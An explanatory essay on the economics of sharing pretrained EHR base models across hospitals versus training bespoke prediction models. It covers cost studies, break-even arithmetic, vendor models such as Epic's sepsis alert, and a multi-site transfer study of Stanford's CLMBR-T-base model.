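# Shared base models or site-specific training: the economics of healthcare AI

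## Base models in hospitals and the argument for sharing them

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's electronic health record (EHR) to estimate the probability of an outcome, such as death during the hospital stay or readmission within a month of discharge. These models rely mainly on the diagnoses, drugs, procedures and laboratory tests that staff enter in the record under standard codes. Hospitals use the probabilities to decide who gets a specialist's visit or a follow-up call.

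Hospitals have usually built or bought AI models one at a time. A team trains each bespoke model from scratch to do one task at one site, meaning one hospital or health system with its own patients, coding habits and records. In recent years researchers have proposed that one institution train a large general-purpose model on the records of a great many patients, and that other hospitals adapt it. This is a base model, though much of the literature calls it a foundation model. The case for sharing base models is largely economic and depends on how much of the work of building a bespoke model a hospital could skip.

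### One model for one task

For example, a hospital would like to know at discharge which patients are likely to be readmitted within 30 days, so that a nurse can phone them or a clinic can offer them an earlier appointment.

*A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes the programme that the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto (SickKids) launched in 2023 to bring prediction models into use. SickKids screens projects before any work on the data begins, and accepts one only if a clinician is willing to champion it, the outcome is important, fairly common and measurable in the record, and knowing the risk would change care. An accurate readmission score that never led to a phone call, for example, would not meet the last condition.

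Next, engineers extract the records. Record systems show clinicians one patient at a time, but a model needs the same facts about thousands of patients in the same form. Timing causes much of the difficulty. For example, a pulse reading has a time of measurement and a later time of entry. Yan and colleagues advise using the time of entry, because a model in live use cannot use a value that nobody has entered yet.

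The team then defines the outcome precisely enough for a computer to apply it. In *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*, Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024) predicted readmission at midnight on the day of discharge, using everything in the record up to then, and counted a positive if the patient returned in the following 30 days. They kept one randomly chosen admission per patient. With this definition, 6.0% of the SickKids patients came back, compared with 0.6% of the adults in a dataset from a Boston hospital.

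Each training example also needs a label, the known answer. For readmission, a program can work out the labels from admission dates. *Language Models Are An Effective Representation Learning Technique For Electronic Health Record Data* (Steinberg, Jung and colleagues, 2020) reports 187,866 discharges labelled this way at Stanford, of which 29,693 ended in a readmission. For other outcomes, somebody has to read charts. Labels can also be correct but useless to clinicians. A SickKids team set out to predict which heart patients would die or receive a transplant, then noticed that every transplant recipient had already been on the waiting list, so predicting transplants would have given clinicians information they already had. The team changed the label to death or joining the list.

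The team then trains a model, usually by turning each record into a row of counts (how many times each diagnosis, drug or test appears, perhaps with recent months counted separately) and fitting gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. The team holds some patients back for testing. Guo and colleagues used 70% for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for the final test.

### Two ways to grade a prediction

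Accuracy here has two parts. The first is discrimination, meaning how well the model ranks patients by risk. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For readmission, this is the chance that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who came back than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Steinberg and colleagues reached 0.809 on readmission with simple code counts, so their model ranked about 81 in 100 such pairs correctly.

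AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, not whether the predicted percentages are accurate. If a hospital halved every prediction from an accurate model, the AUROC would stay the same, but the hospital would expect only half the readmissions it will get. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed rates. Among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 in 100 should have the event. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two British models of heart disease risk that ranked patients almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776. The second overestimated risk. At the customary 20% cut-off, it selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated model. Guo and colleagues sort patients into ten groups by predicted risk and compare predictions with outcomes in each group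 to calculate the expected calibration error. A lower error means better calibration.

### Into the ward

A model that passes these tests still needs a cut-off above which it raises an alert. Yan and colleagues work through a hypothetical project with 930 cases over ten months, 205 of which have the outcome. A low cut-off produces 494 alerts and catches 154 of the 205, while a high one produces 72 alerts and catches 39. Clinicians choose a cut-off based on how many alerts the staff can act on.

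Engineers then connect the model to the hospital's software so that it runs, for example, every morning before rounds and its results appear in the record or in a pharmacist's email. SickKids first conducts a silent trial, in which the model runs on live data but clinicians do not see its output. If the model predicts readmission within 30 days, the trial has to last more than 30 days so that the predictions can be checked.

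Monitoring continues for as long as the model is in use, because patients, treatments and coding habits change. SickKids compares the past month's inputs and predictions with the development data every night. If the phone calls keep high-risk patients at home, this comparison becomes harder to interpret, because the model's correct warnings look like false alarms.

To predict deaths as well, the same hospital's team has to define outcomes and collect labels again. Engineers at another hospital that wants the readmission model have to repeat much of this work on their own records.

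### Pretraining on medical events

Base models add a stage before any of these tasks. Patients with a given outcome make up a small fraction of a hospital's records, and Steinberg and colleagues reasoned that a model could first learn from everybody else as well. They treated a record as a document in which the medical codes are the words. Here is a short one, for an invented woman of 71:

| Date | Coded events, in order |
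|---|---|
| 3 February 2025 | clinic visit; type 2 diabetes; metformin |
| 11 October 2025 | emergency visit; shortness of breath; chest X-ray; heart failure; furosemide (a diuretic); admission |
| 16 October 2025 | discharge home |

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next event in a patient's timeline, *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ. At each position *t*, the model uses *x*₁ to *x*ₜ to compute a probability for every code in its vocabulary, and the training procedure compares this prediction with the code that actually came next. If the model gives furosemide a probability of 0.30 after "heart failure" and furosemide is the next code, the penalty is −ln 0.30, or about 1.20. With a probability of 0.60, the penalty would have been 0.51. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average penalty across all patients, and it needs no labels because the record itself contains each answer.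 *Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (Fries, 2025) states the hypothesis behind the method, which is that a model that accurately predicts future health states already covers many of the things people want medical AI to do.

Steinberg and colleagues' first version, CLMBR, predicted all of the next day's codes at once. Its successor, *CLMBR-T-Base*, from Nigam Shah's group at Stanford, predicts one code at a time, as text models predict words. According to its model card, it has 141 million parameters and a vocabulary of 65,536 codes, and it was trained on records from 2.57 million Stanford patients. The vocabulary follows OMOP, a common data model, meaning an agreed format and set of codes that hospitals translate their records into.

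The simplest way to use such a model is frozen, without changing its parameters. For the invented patient, the hospital feeds in her timeline up to midnight on 16 October and gets back a list of 768 numbers. No single number has a clinical meaning, but together they summarise her history, because the model computes its predictions about the next event from them.

A task head turns the summary into a prediction. Guo and colleagues use logistic regression. The head multiplies each of the 768 numbers by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting a readmission head therefore means estimating 769 values from labelled discharges, while the 141 million parameters underneath stay put. A head for long hospital stays needs its own labels and its own 769 values, but it uses the same frozen model. (A hospital can also adjust the base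 model's parameters for each task, which is called fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues left this out, as the more conservative test.)

Continued pretraining adapts the model to a site. Starting from the shared parameters, the hospital trains the model further to predict the next event in its own unlabelled records. If its doctors usually order an ultrasound of the heart before prescribing furosemide, the model's probabilities shift accordingly. The hospital then fits task heads as before. *EHRAdapt* (2026) still uses this method for rare clinical events, freezing the model after continued pretraining and fitting one head per task. Some newer models have no task heads. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) simulates many possible futures for a patient and takes the share that contain an event as that event's probability.

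### Where "modular components" comes from

The 2020 CLMBR paper made a limited version of the economic argument. Steinberg and colleagues conceded that pretraining is expensive, but called it a one-time cost per institution that a hospital could spread over many clinical outcomes. The savings would come from reusing the model across tasks within one hospital.

Jason Fries, Scott Fleming, Michael Wornow and Nigam Shah widened the argument for sharing base models in *How Foundation Models Can Advance AI in Healthcare*, a December 2022 essay for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Researchers had built roughly 593 models to predict outcomes for COVID-19 patients, they note, and practically none reached patient care. They blame hospitals' practice of custom-building models, at upwards of $200,000 for a single task. They want to replace the mindset of "one model, one datapull, one project"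 with models that are cheaper to build and have reusable parts. The cost of prototyping, validating and deploying a model for one purpose, such as finding patients with undiagnosed artery disease in the legs, would then be spread over many others.

The essay's idea of a module is based on two comparisons. The first is with software, where developers can download a trained model from websites such as Hugging Face and build on it instead of starting again. The second is with the standard interfaces that hospital programs already use to request patient data. Teams could send records to a base model through a similar interface and get back output they could build on. With the first kind of sharing, the hospital has its own copy of the model, whereas with the second somebody else runs it.

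Guo and colleagues, who included three of the essay's four writers (Fries, Fleming and Shah), adopted the phrase in 2024. Their abstract opens by describing foundation models as "modular components" for many downstream tasks. After adapting the Stanford model to the Toronto and Boston records with encouraging results, they recommended shared base models on the same grounds. They also made the saving across hospitals explicit, proposing that the field develop larger shared models and recipes for refining them locally instead of training bespoke models at every site. The image remains in use. *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*, a study of US-trained patient representations in an Italian hospital, describes such models as "critical building blocks".

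### The argument in five premises

Neither the Stanford essayists nor Guo and colleagues set their reasoning out step by step. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. Building a separate model for each task at each site repeats costly work. The readmission team and the mortality team at one hospital each define an outcome, gather labels, train and validate, and the hospital across town does the same. Buying a finished model does not end the repetition if the buyer must retrain it. The Stanford HAI essay gives the case of Epic, a large vendor of record systems, which began retraining its sepsis model on each hospital's data after critics faulted its performance.

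2. A model pretrained once captures what sites have in common. Heart failure leads to diuretics in Toronto as it does in California, and a model that has encoded this at one hospital need not learn it again at the next. The essayists distinguish biological inputs such as laboratory results, which are fairly stable from one population to another, from care patterns, which tend to be specific to a hospital. The premise requires that enough of what the model learns be of the stable kind.

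3. Adapting the model to a task needs fewer labels than training a bespoke one. The base model has already condensed the record, so the labelled examples have only to fit a small head. This matters most where the outcome is rare or where clinicians must label by hand. Fries, in *Model Hubs for Medical AI*, draws it as two steps: pretrain on the entire patient population, then adapt with a small labelled set.

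4. Refining the model for a site takes less data and computing than starting afresh. Continued pretraining begins from parameters that already predict medical events tolerably well, so it should need fewer local records and less machine time than pretraining a new model. A hospital content with frozen use can do without this premise. One whose patients differ greatly from the original population probably cannot.

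5. Hospitals can obtain the model and adapt it. Somebody must release the parameters or offer access to them, on terms that allow the intended use. The hospital, for its part, must translate its records into the format the model expects and employ people who can fit and test the heads. Continued pretraining asks for more: large numbers of local records, suitable computers and staff who know how to run the training.

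## The cost of one model per task per hospital, and what sharing could save

The first premise is that separate models repeat costly work. The best-known figure for that cost comes from Sendak, Balu and Schulman (2017), who reported in *Barriers to Achieving Economies of Scale in Analysis of EHR Data* that Duke University's health system in North Carolina spent $217,138 to validate one application and integrate it into clinical work. The application searches health records for high-risk patients with chronic kidney disease who should see a specialist. They estimated that repeating the effort at every multihospital system in the United States would cost $38.8 million, equivalent to about 179 organisations each paying what Duke paid.

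### What Duke's money bought

Duke did not build the model behind its figures, so they are weaker evidence for sharing a base model than they appear. Sendak, D'Arcy and colleagues (2020), in *A Path for Translation of Machine Learning Products into Healthcare Delivery*, identify the model as the Kidney Failure Risk Equation, a regression formula that Canadian researchers published in 2011. The simplest version uses a patient's age, sex, one blood test and one urine test to estimate the probability of kidney failure within a few years. By 2016 researchers had validated it on patients from more than 30 countries, and anyone can use it on a website.

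Duke therefore started with a model that somebody else had already trained and tested, as advocates of sharing want every hospital to do, and it still spent nearly $220,000.

Much of the expense comes from how Duke uses the equation. The programme follows patients of Duke Connected Care, which Duke Health's *Population Health Management Program Helps Improve Kidney Care* describes as a provider-led organisation accountable for the cost and quality of their care. According to Health Data Management's *Predictive modeling improves care, cuts costs for kidney patients*, a kidney specialist, a care manager and a pharmacist meet to review each patient at risk, using a web tool that shows the relevant parts of the record. Before these reviews can happen, engineers have to find the right laboratory values for thousands of people, check them, calculate the risks and build the display. None of this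 becomes cheaper if a more sophisticated model replaces the equation.

Data preparation is a more promising place to look for savings. In their 2020 review, Sendak and colleagues cite the Duke project to show how much effort it takes to make raw records usable. They say sites repeat this work because of poor infrastructure and record systems that cannot readily exchange data. A hospital that had already translated its records into a common data model might have skipped some of it. But the saving would have come from the common format, so a four-variable equation would have benefited as much as a model with 141 million parameters.

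The Stanford essay puts the cost of custom-building a model for a single task at more than $200,000, about the same as Duke's figure. If most of that goes to validation and integration, as it did at Duke, a base model can reduce only the remainder.

### What newer studies count

Costings from 2025 and 2026 split in a similar way. Idoko, Paudel and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, used Calgary wages to model the cost of developing and running a tool that finds blocked brain arteries on stroke patients' CT scans. Each training scan takes about 4 minutes to retrieve, 1.5 to process and 22 to label, plus 7 minutes of an engineer's time during training. Priced by the minute, this staff time comes to about 25 Canadian dollars (CAD) per scan, or about CAD 21,000 for all 835 training scans. Development and the first year of running cost CAD 212,000 to 225,000 in total, so the training scans account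 for about a tenth.

Training's true share is probably higher. Idoko and colleagues leave out computing, and they price only the work of repeating a recipe that another team had already developed, without the failed attempts. They also say that their figures illustrate a method and are not exact. But even if training cost three times their estimate, most of the money would still go to other things.

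They estimate that the tool pays for itself in the first year if it handles 3,992 patients, and they compare this with the roughly 5,000 strokes a year in the whole province of Alberta. But a hospital that treats a few hundred of those patients would lose money in the first year even if it got the trained model free, because removing that CAD 21,000 cost lowers the threshold only to about 3,600 patients. Splitting the running costs with other hospitals would help it more.

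*Cost-Benefit Analysis of Preventing Acute Care Use in Oncology Patients* (2025) estimates the cost of a tool that predicts which cancer patients will need emergency or inpatient care after treatment. It budgets $1 million in the first year for software integration, staff training and compliance with IT standards, then $200,000 a year for maintenance. A quarter of a nurse's time and half of an advanced practitioner's add $112,765 a year. The six-year total is about $2.7 million. The prediction model is a LASSO regression, a standard method that keeps only the most useful variables, and it is cheap to fit. A base model that saved $100,000 in development costs would reduce the six-year total by less than 4%.

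These are planning assumptions, and the million dollars looks high beside Duke's figure. Another sum falls nearer to Duke's. The 2020 review lists a federal grant of about $700,000 to extend Emory University's sepsis model to three sites, or some $233,000 a site. (A grant may of course pay for research as well as installation.)

Monitoring is the cost hospitals can most easily leave out. KFF Health News reported in *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* that Stanford spent 115 staff hours over eight to ten months auditing two models for fairness and reliability. The article also describes a University of Pennsylvania model that prompts cancer doctors to discuss end-of-life preferences with patients likely to die. The model became 7 percentage points worse at predicting deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic. Ravi Parikh, who led the study that found the problem, said the model failed hundreds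 of times to prompt a conversation.

Many organisations would not notice a problem with a model after deployment. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment. The trade publication DHInsights, in *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026), reported that health systems almost everywhere now vet a tool before launch but lag in checking it eighteen months later. A hospital's actual spending may therefore understate the cost of running a model properly.

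### The arithmetic of sharing

A simple formula separates the costs that sharing can reduce from those it cannot. Suppose that *N* sites each want models for *T* tasks. Building one bespoke model costs *b*. Validating it, integrating it into the hospital's software and monitoring it costs *v*. If every site works alone, the total is

*N* × *T* × (*b* + *v*)

Under sharing, somebody pays *F* once to pretrain the base model. Each site pays *s* to prepare its records in the format the model expects. Each task at each site then costs *a*, for adapting the model, plus the same *v* as before:

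*F* + *N* × *s* + *N* × *T* × (*a* + *v*)

Both totals contain *N* × *T* × *v*, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The saving from sharing is

*N* × *T* × (*b* − *a*) − *N* × *s* − *F*

Sharing saves nothing on validation, integration or monitoring. Its whole benefit is the gap between building and adapting, multiplied by the number of models, and that gap has to pay for the pretraining and the preparation of records. Dividing by *N* and setting the saving to zero gives the number of tasks at which a site breaks even:

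*T* = (*s* + *F*/*N*) / (*b* − *a*)

In the Duke estimate, *T* is 1, *N* is about 179 and *b* is zero. All of the $38.8 million therefore comes from *v*, and adapting a base model would only add to it.

The figures in this example are illustrative and don't come from any hospital's accounts. If pretraining costs $5 million, including staff, and 50 sites share it, each site pays $100,000. If preparing a site's records costs $150,000, a bespoke model $120,000 and an adaptation $20,000, the site breaks even at (150,000 + 100,000) / (120,000 − 20,000) = 2.5 tasks, so it saves money from its third model onwards. With 500 sites, each site's share of pretraining falls to $10,000 and the break-even point to 1.6 tasks.

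Adding more sites would barely lower the number of tasks each hospital needs to break even, which cannot fall below 1.5 while record preparation costs $150,000. Having fewer sites would raise it sharply, and a hospital that pretrained the same model alone would need 52 tasks to recover the cost. One institution could therefore spread the cost of pretraining over its own clinical outcomes, as Steinberg and colleagues originally argued, only if it were a very large user or the model were much cheaper.

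Although *v* does not affect the break-even point, it still determines how much sharing changes a budget. The table uses the same illustrative numbers for 50 sites, with Duke's figure, rounded to $217,000, as the cost of putting each model into use.

| Models the site wants | Cost if bespoke | Cost with a shared base model | Effect of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $337,000 | $487,000 | $150,000 more |
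| 3 | $1,011,000 | $961,000 | $50,000 less |
| 10 | $3,370,000 | $2,620,000 | $750,000 less |

A site with ten models saves about 22%. Adding more models cannot raise the saving above 30%, which is the $100,000 gap divided by the $337,000 total cost of each bespoke model. The ceiling would be 83% if only building costs were counted.

Several of the assumptions could be wrong, and not all in the same direction. The formula uses the same *b* for every bespoke model, but a hospital's second model can reuse some of the data extraction and code from its first, which narrows the gap between *b* and *a*. If the gap were $50,000, a site in the group of 50 would need five tasks to break even. Continued pretraining on the site's own records would add to *s*, and an extra $50,000 for staff and computing would raise the break-even from 2.5 tasks to 3.

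Models also need refitting. A hospital that has to rebuild a model after a pandemic pays some of *b* again, whereas a hospital using a base model may only have to fit a new task head. Over several years this favours sharing. But the base model also goes out of date, and a hospital that adopts a new version has to refit and validate all its heads at the same time.

The assumption that *v* is the same on both sides deserves the most suspicion, because *v* is so large that a small difference can change the answer. If a shared model came with well-documented tests and ready-made monitoring software that cut each site's *v* by a tenth, or about $22,000, the break-even for 50 sites would fall from 2.5 tasks to about 2. If instead a hospital's safety committee took longer to review a model whose training data it had never seen, and *v* rose by a tenth, the break-even would rise to 3.2. The Duke,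 Calgary and oncology figures don't show which is more likely, because each concerns a single tool.

### Sites that want many models and sites that want one

For small hospitals, the state of their records matters more than the size of the group. In the example, a hospital that wants only a readmission score pays $150,000 more by joining than by building its own model. Adding partners would not close that gap, because preparing the hospital's own records accounts for most of the extra cost. If the hospital already kept its records in the common data model, so that *s* was only $30,000, the break-even with 500 sites would fall to 0.4 tasks, and joining would save money even for a single model.

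Hospitals that want many models are often those that can already afford them. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 review, cites a finding that 65% of hospitals used predictive models and 44% assessed them for bias, with higher rates mainly at larger and more profitable hospitals.

A hospital's budget also limits how many models it can deploy. At the illustrative costs, a site with $3 million could put 8 bespoke models or 11 adapted ones into use, while a site with $600,000 could deploy only one of either kind. Jain, Cheatham and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* that most AI tools bring a hospital no new revenue, so the money for them comes from an IT budget that also covers software, equipment, security and salaries. The validation cost therefore limits *T* even though it cancels in the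 formula, and it may keep many hospitals below the break-even.

Hospitals can share some of *v* without sharing a model. Jain and colleagues propose common software and guidelines for testing AI tools locally, and note that Epic has released validation software to which two academic groups contributed code. Such software would help a hospital with bespoke models as much as one with a base model. A single hospital could also save money by running its tools on one platform. *From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms* (2026) projects that a platform with shared data access and governance would become cheaper than separate tools by the third year, and would save a pilot hospital more than $8.2 million by the fifth. The paper says this pattern "confirms" the economics, but it is a forecast based on the paper's own assumptions. Sharing data access and governance could still plausibly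 save money, and those savings do not depend on pretraining.

### Buying a finished model instead

The comparison so far assumes that a hospital without a base model builds its own models, but many hospitals buy them. A vendor develops a model once and sells it to hundreds of hospitals, so they share the development cost even without a base model. If a vendor spent $2 million on one model and had 100 customers, each customer's share would be $20,000, the same as the adaptation cost in the example, and the customer would not also have to pay for pretraining.

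A vendor of record systems has a further advantage because its model is already in the software that clinicians use. The 2020 review by Sendak and colleagues attributes the rapid adoption of these vendors' models to the effort needed to integrate other models. The vendor can therefore reduce *v*, which a shared base model does not change.

Price can spoil this arrangement, since nothing obliges a vendor to pass its savings on to hospitals. *Value of AI in Critical Care Using Real-World Evidence*, a 2026 Korean study of a tool that predicts deaths in intensive care, assumes a cost of about $890 per monitored admission. The developer supplied that figure because Korea has no set fee for such monitoring. At that price, a unit with 1,000 admissions a year would pay about $890,000 a year, more than twice the illustrative cost of building and deploying a bespoke model.

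The vendor's arithmetic also works only if one finished model is accurate at every hospital that buys it. The best-known test of this is Epic's model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early antibiotics matter. Epic fitted a regression model to about 405,000 hospital encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*). They measured an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documentation. At the alert threshold they tested, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Only about 12% of the flagged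 patients had sepsis. Epic objected that the Michigan team had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before live use. That objection partly supports the criticism, because tuning at each site is one of the costs that a finished product was supposed to remove.

The news site STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic was overhauling its sepsis model. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and made the model rely less on antibiotic orders. Doctors tend to place those orders once they already suspect sepsis, so alarms based on them come late. Epic also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

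The last change matters most for costs. Epic used to sell one finished model and now sells a design that each hospital refits, which is close to what advocates of base models propose. But Epic's customers already hold their records in Epic's format and need no pretrained model, so they avoid most of *s* and all of *F*. The sepsis case therefore supports local adaptation but not base models. A base model would not have prevented the other two faults either. A hospital that fitted a task head to a poor definition of sepsis would still have got a poor sepsis model.

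A hospital that runs Epic's software and wants only a sepsis alert therefore has little financial reason to join a shared base model. A hospital that wants ten predictions no vendor sells, such as deterioration in a rare childhood disease, has more reason to join, because it would otherwise pay *b* ten times. But the adaptation cost stays near $20,000 only if a model trained on another hospital's patients works well enough on the local records that a small head is sufficient.

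## One Stanford model tested at two other hospitals

Until 2023, outsiders could do little to test whether a base model for coded records worked at other hospitals, because developers had released hardly any. *The shaky foundations of large language models and foundation models* (Wornow, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 84 base models for medical records that had appeared before March 2023, of which 50 handled clinical or biomedical text and 34 handled patients' timelines, mostly as codes. Developers had released the parameters of almost all the text models but very few of the timeline models, so outsiders usually had to retrain a timeline model on other records to verify it.

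Wornow and colleagues also reviewed the evidence for six benefits that advocates claimed for base models: better predictions, fewer labels, cheaper deployment, new abilities at large scale, the use of several kinds of data at once, and new ways for people to work with the software. Almost all developers of timeline models had tested accuracy, and a fair number had tested whether their models needed fewer labels. There was little evidence for the other four benefits. Developers also chose different tasks and defined tasks with the same name differently, which made the models hard to compare. The reviewers included all four people who wrote the Stanford essay on sharing, who had themselves argued for base models.

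Stanford's release of CLMBR-T-base allowed Guo and colleagues to test the model at two hospitals that were not involved in training it.

### The hospitals, the tasks and the competing models

The model's training data came from 2.57 million patients treated at Stanford's adult and children's hospitals between 2008 and 2022. *Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders*, which uses CLMBR-T-base for comparison, estimates that these records held about 1.8 billion events, or 706 per patient. It gives the model's context window as 496 codes.

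The first test site was SickKids in Toronto, whose data covered 1.8 million patients from 2018 to 2023. The second was Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, whose data came from MIMIC-IV, a public research dataset of 340,000 patients treated in its emergency department or intensive care. Guo and colleagues selected 37,960 inpatients from SickKids, with a median age of 7, and 44,055 from MIMIC-IV, with a median age of 56. Stanford had treated both children and adults, so neither group was entirely new to its model.

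Three of the eight tasks were operational: predicting death during the stay, a stay of at least seven days, and readmission within 30 days. The other five were predicting dangerous laboratory results later in the stay: very low blood sugar (hypoglycaemia), very low sodium (hyponatraemia), very high potassium (hyperkalaemia), a very low platelet count (thrombocytopenia) and severe anaemia. Except for readmission, every prediction used the record up to midnight on the day of admission and excluded patients who had already had the outcome.

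Guo and colleagues compared four ways of making these predictions.

- **Gradient boosting.** This is the bespoke model. For each patient they counted every code in the past day, the past week and all earlier time, which produced about 30,000 columns in Toronto and 80,000 in Boston. They then tuned a separate model for each task.
- **Frozen use.** They fitted task heads to the Stanford model as released.
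- **Continued pretraining.** They ran this at each site until the Stanford model's next-event predictions stopped improving, and then fitted the heads.
- **Local pretraining.** They trained a new base model of the same design from scratch, on up to 1.6 million patients (100 million events) in Toronto and 290,000 patients (180 million events) in Boston.

They kept the test patients out of all pretraining.

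### Average accuracy

The table gives averages over the eight tasks.

| Model | AUROC, SickKids | AUROC, Boston | Calibration error, SickKids | Calibration error, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.855 | 0.807 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| Stanford model, frozen | 0.880 | 0.828 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Stanford model, continued pretraining | 0.901 | 0.848 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| Local base model | 0.900 | 0.850 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

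The frozen model's lead over gradient boosting was not statistically significant at either site. In Toronto the estimated lead was 0.024, with a 95% interval from −0.009 to 0.072. Guo and colleagues calculated these intervals by resampling both patients and tasks, so the intervals also reflect how much the result would vary with different tasks. With only eight tasks, a real but modest advantage could easily go undetected. A cautious reading is that a frozen model from another hospital did about as well as custom models trained on all the local labels. That is already useful for a hospital without the staff to build 30,000 columns of features.

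Continued pretraining produced a significant lead of 0.044 in Toronto (0.013 to 0.099) and 0.039 in Boston (0.009 to 0.075). The adapted model would put roughly four more pairs of patients in every hundred in the right order.

The local base model beat the frozen Stanford model by 0.019 in Toronto and 0.023 in Boston, and both differences were significant. The Stanford model lost some accuracy in transfer, partly because its fixed vocabulary lacks many local codes. Continued pretraining recovered essentially all of the lost accuracy.

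Base models from the other two hospitals did not transfer as well as Stanford's. Averaging Guo and colleagues' per-task figures gives 0.782 for the Toronto model in Boston and 0.851 for the Boston model in Toronto, both slightly worse than gradient boosting. Continued pretraining raised these to 0.820 and 0.886, still short of the adapted Stanford model. Guo and colleagues conclude that a larger and more diverse patient population makes a base model easier to adapt. That is plausible, but the Stanford data had more patients, at least ten times as many events, and both children and adults, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences.

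The calibration results are probably less impressive than they look. Boosting's error of 0.015 means its predicted risks were off by about 1.5 percentage points on average, which is a lot when hyponatraemia affects 0.2% of the children. But logistic regression, which all the task heads use, tends to be well calibrated already, whereas boosted trees often need a separate correction. The paper describes no such correction for the models trained on all the data. A hospital could easily add one, which might close much of the gap.

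### Which tasks produced the gains

The averages conceal large differences between tasks. These are the AUROCs at SickKids.

| Task | Patients with the outcome | Gradient boosting | Frozen | Continued pretraining | Local base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 216 | 0.893 | 0.941 | 0.957 | 0.968 |
| Stay of 7 days or more | 6,115 | 0.866 | 0.815 | 0.839 | 0.847 |
| Readmission in 30 days | 2,275 | 0.783 | 0.774 | 0.804 | 0.774 |
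| Hypoglycaemia | 459 | 0.880 | 0.915 | 0.918 | 0.924 |
| Hyponatraemia | 92 | 0.783 | 0.925 | 0.957 | 0.936 |
| Hyperkalaemia | 352 | 0.749 | 0.793 | 0.822 | 0.848 |
| Thrombocytopenia | 726 | 0.953 | 0.962 | 0.967 | 0.966 |
| Anaemia | 1,073 | 0.919 | 0.918 | 0.946 | 0.932 |

Hyponatraemia does much of the work. With 92 cases in total, the 15% of patients held back for testing included only about 14 of them, and boosting's score of 0.783 has an interval from 0.579 to 0.957. Without that row, the frozen model's average lead over boosting falls from 0.027 to 0.011, and the adapted model's from 0.048 to 0.030. (These are plain averages of the rows, so they differ slightly from the published gaps.)

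The frozen model followed the same pattern in Boston. It was 0.100 better than boosting on hyperkalaemia and 0.076 better on readmission, which only 259 patients experienced, but its gains and losses on the other six tasks nearly cancelled out. The adapted model's advantage was spread much more evenly. It beat boosting on seven of the eight tasks in Toronto and six of the eight in Boston, so the case for continued pretraining is considerably stronger than the case for frozen use.

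Length of stay is the clear exception. Gradient boosting scored 0.866 to the adapted model's 0.839 at SickKids, and 0.831 to 0.823 in Boston. Long stays were the most common outcome at both sites, so the Toronto team could train its boosting model on roughly 4,300 positive examples and had little need for data from elsewhere. Discharge habits also differ between hospitals, which might favour a model trained only on local patients. But they cannot be the whole explanation, because the base model trained entirely on SickKids records also scored lower than boosting, at 0.847. The 30,000 raw counts apparently contain some information useful for this task that is lost when they are summarised in 768 numbers.

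### Results with few labels

Guo and colleagues then limited the labelled examples for each task to between 2 and 1,024, half of them positive where enough cases existed. To keep the comparison fair, they removed the task's training patients from the pretraining data. Averaged over these sizes, AUROC was 13% higher for the frozen model than for boosting, and 19% higher for the adapted model than for boosting.

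| Labelled examples | SickKids: boosting | SickKids: frozen | SickKids: continued | Boston: boosting | Boston: frozen | Boston: continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.586 | 0.770 | 0.807 | 0.567 | 0.725 | 0.765 |
| 128 | 0.752 | 0.820 | 0.850 | 0.710 | 0.758 | 0.798 |
| 1,024 | 0.809 | 0.835 | 0.860 | 0.775 | 0.768 | 0.807 |
| All | 0.855 | 0.880 | 0.901 | 0.807 | 0.828 | 0.848 |

The average gains come in large part from the smallest samples, where boosted trees did little better than guessing. Boosted trees are a poor choice for 32 examples, and a simple regression on a few well-chosen variables would have been a stronger baseline. By 1,024 examples, the frozen model's advantage had shrunk to 0.025 in Toronto and disappeared in Boston.

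The study's best-known result is that 128 examples, less than 1% of the labels, were enough to roughly match gradient boosting trained on all of them. Only the adapted model did this, scoring 0.850 against boosting's 0.855 in Toronto and 0.798 against 0.807 in Boston. The frozen model still trailed fully trained boosting at both sites with 1,024 examples. A hospital that cannot run continued pretraining should not expect the 128-label result.

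The 128 labels also exclude the validation sets used to tune each head, which Guo and colleagues kept at full size. In Toronto, the validation set was 15% of patients, or about 5,700 labelled admissions. They reasoned that a hospital needs a larger set to evaluate its model anyway, which is fair, but it means the saving applies only to training labels. And because a program can compute the labels for all eight tasks from the record, using fewer would have saved almost no money for these tasks.

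Balanced samples create one further requirement. A head that has learned from equal numbers of sick and well patients overestimates a rare risk. The team corrected each raw prediction *p* with the hospital's true outcome rate *b*:

*p*′ = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)/*b*)

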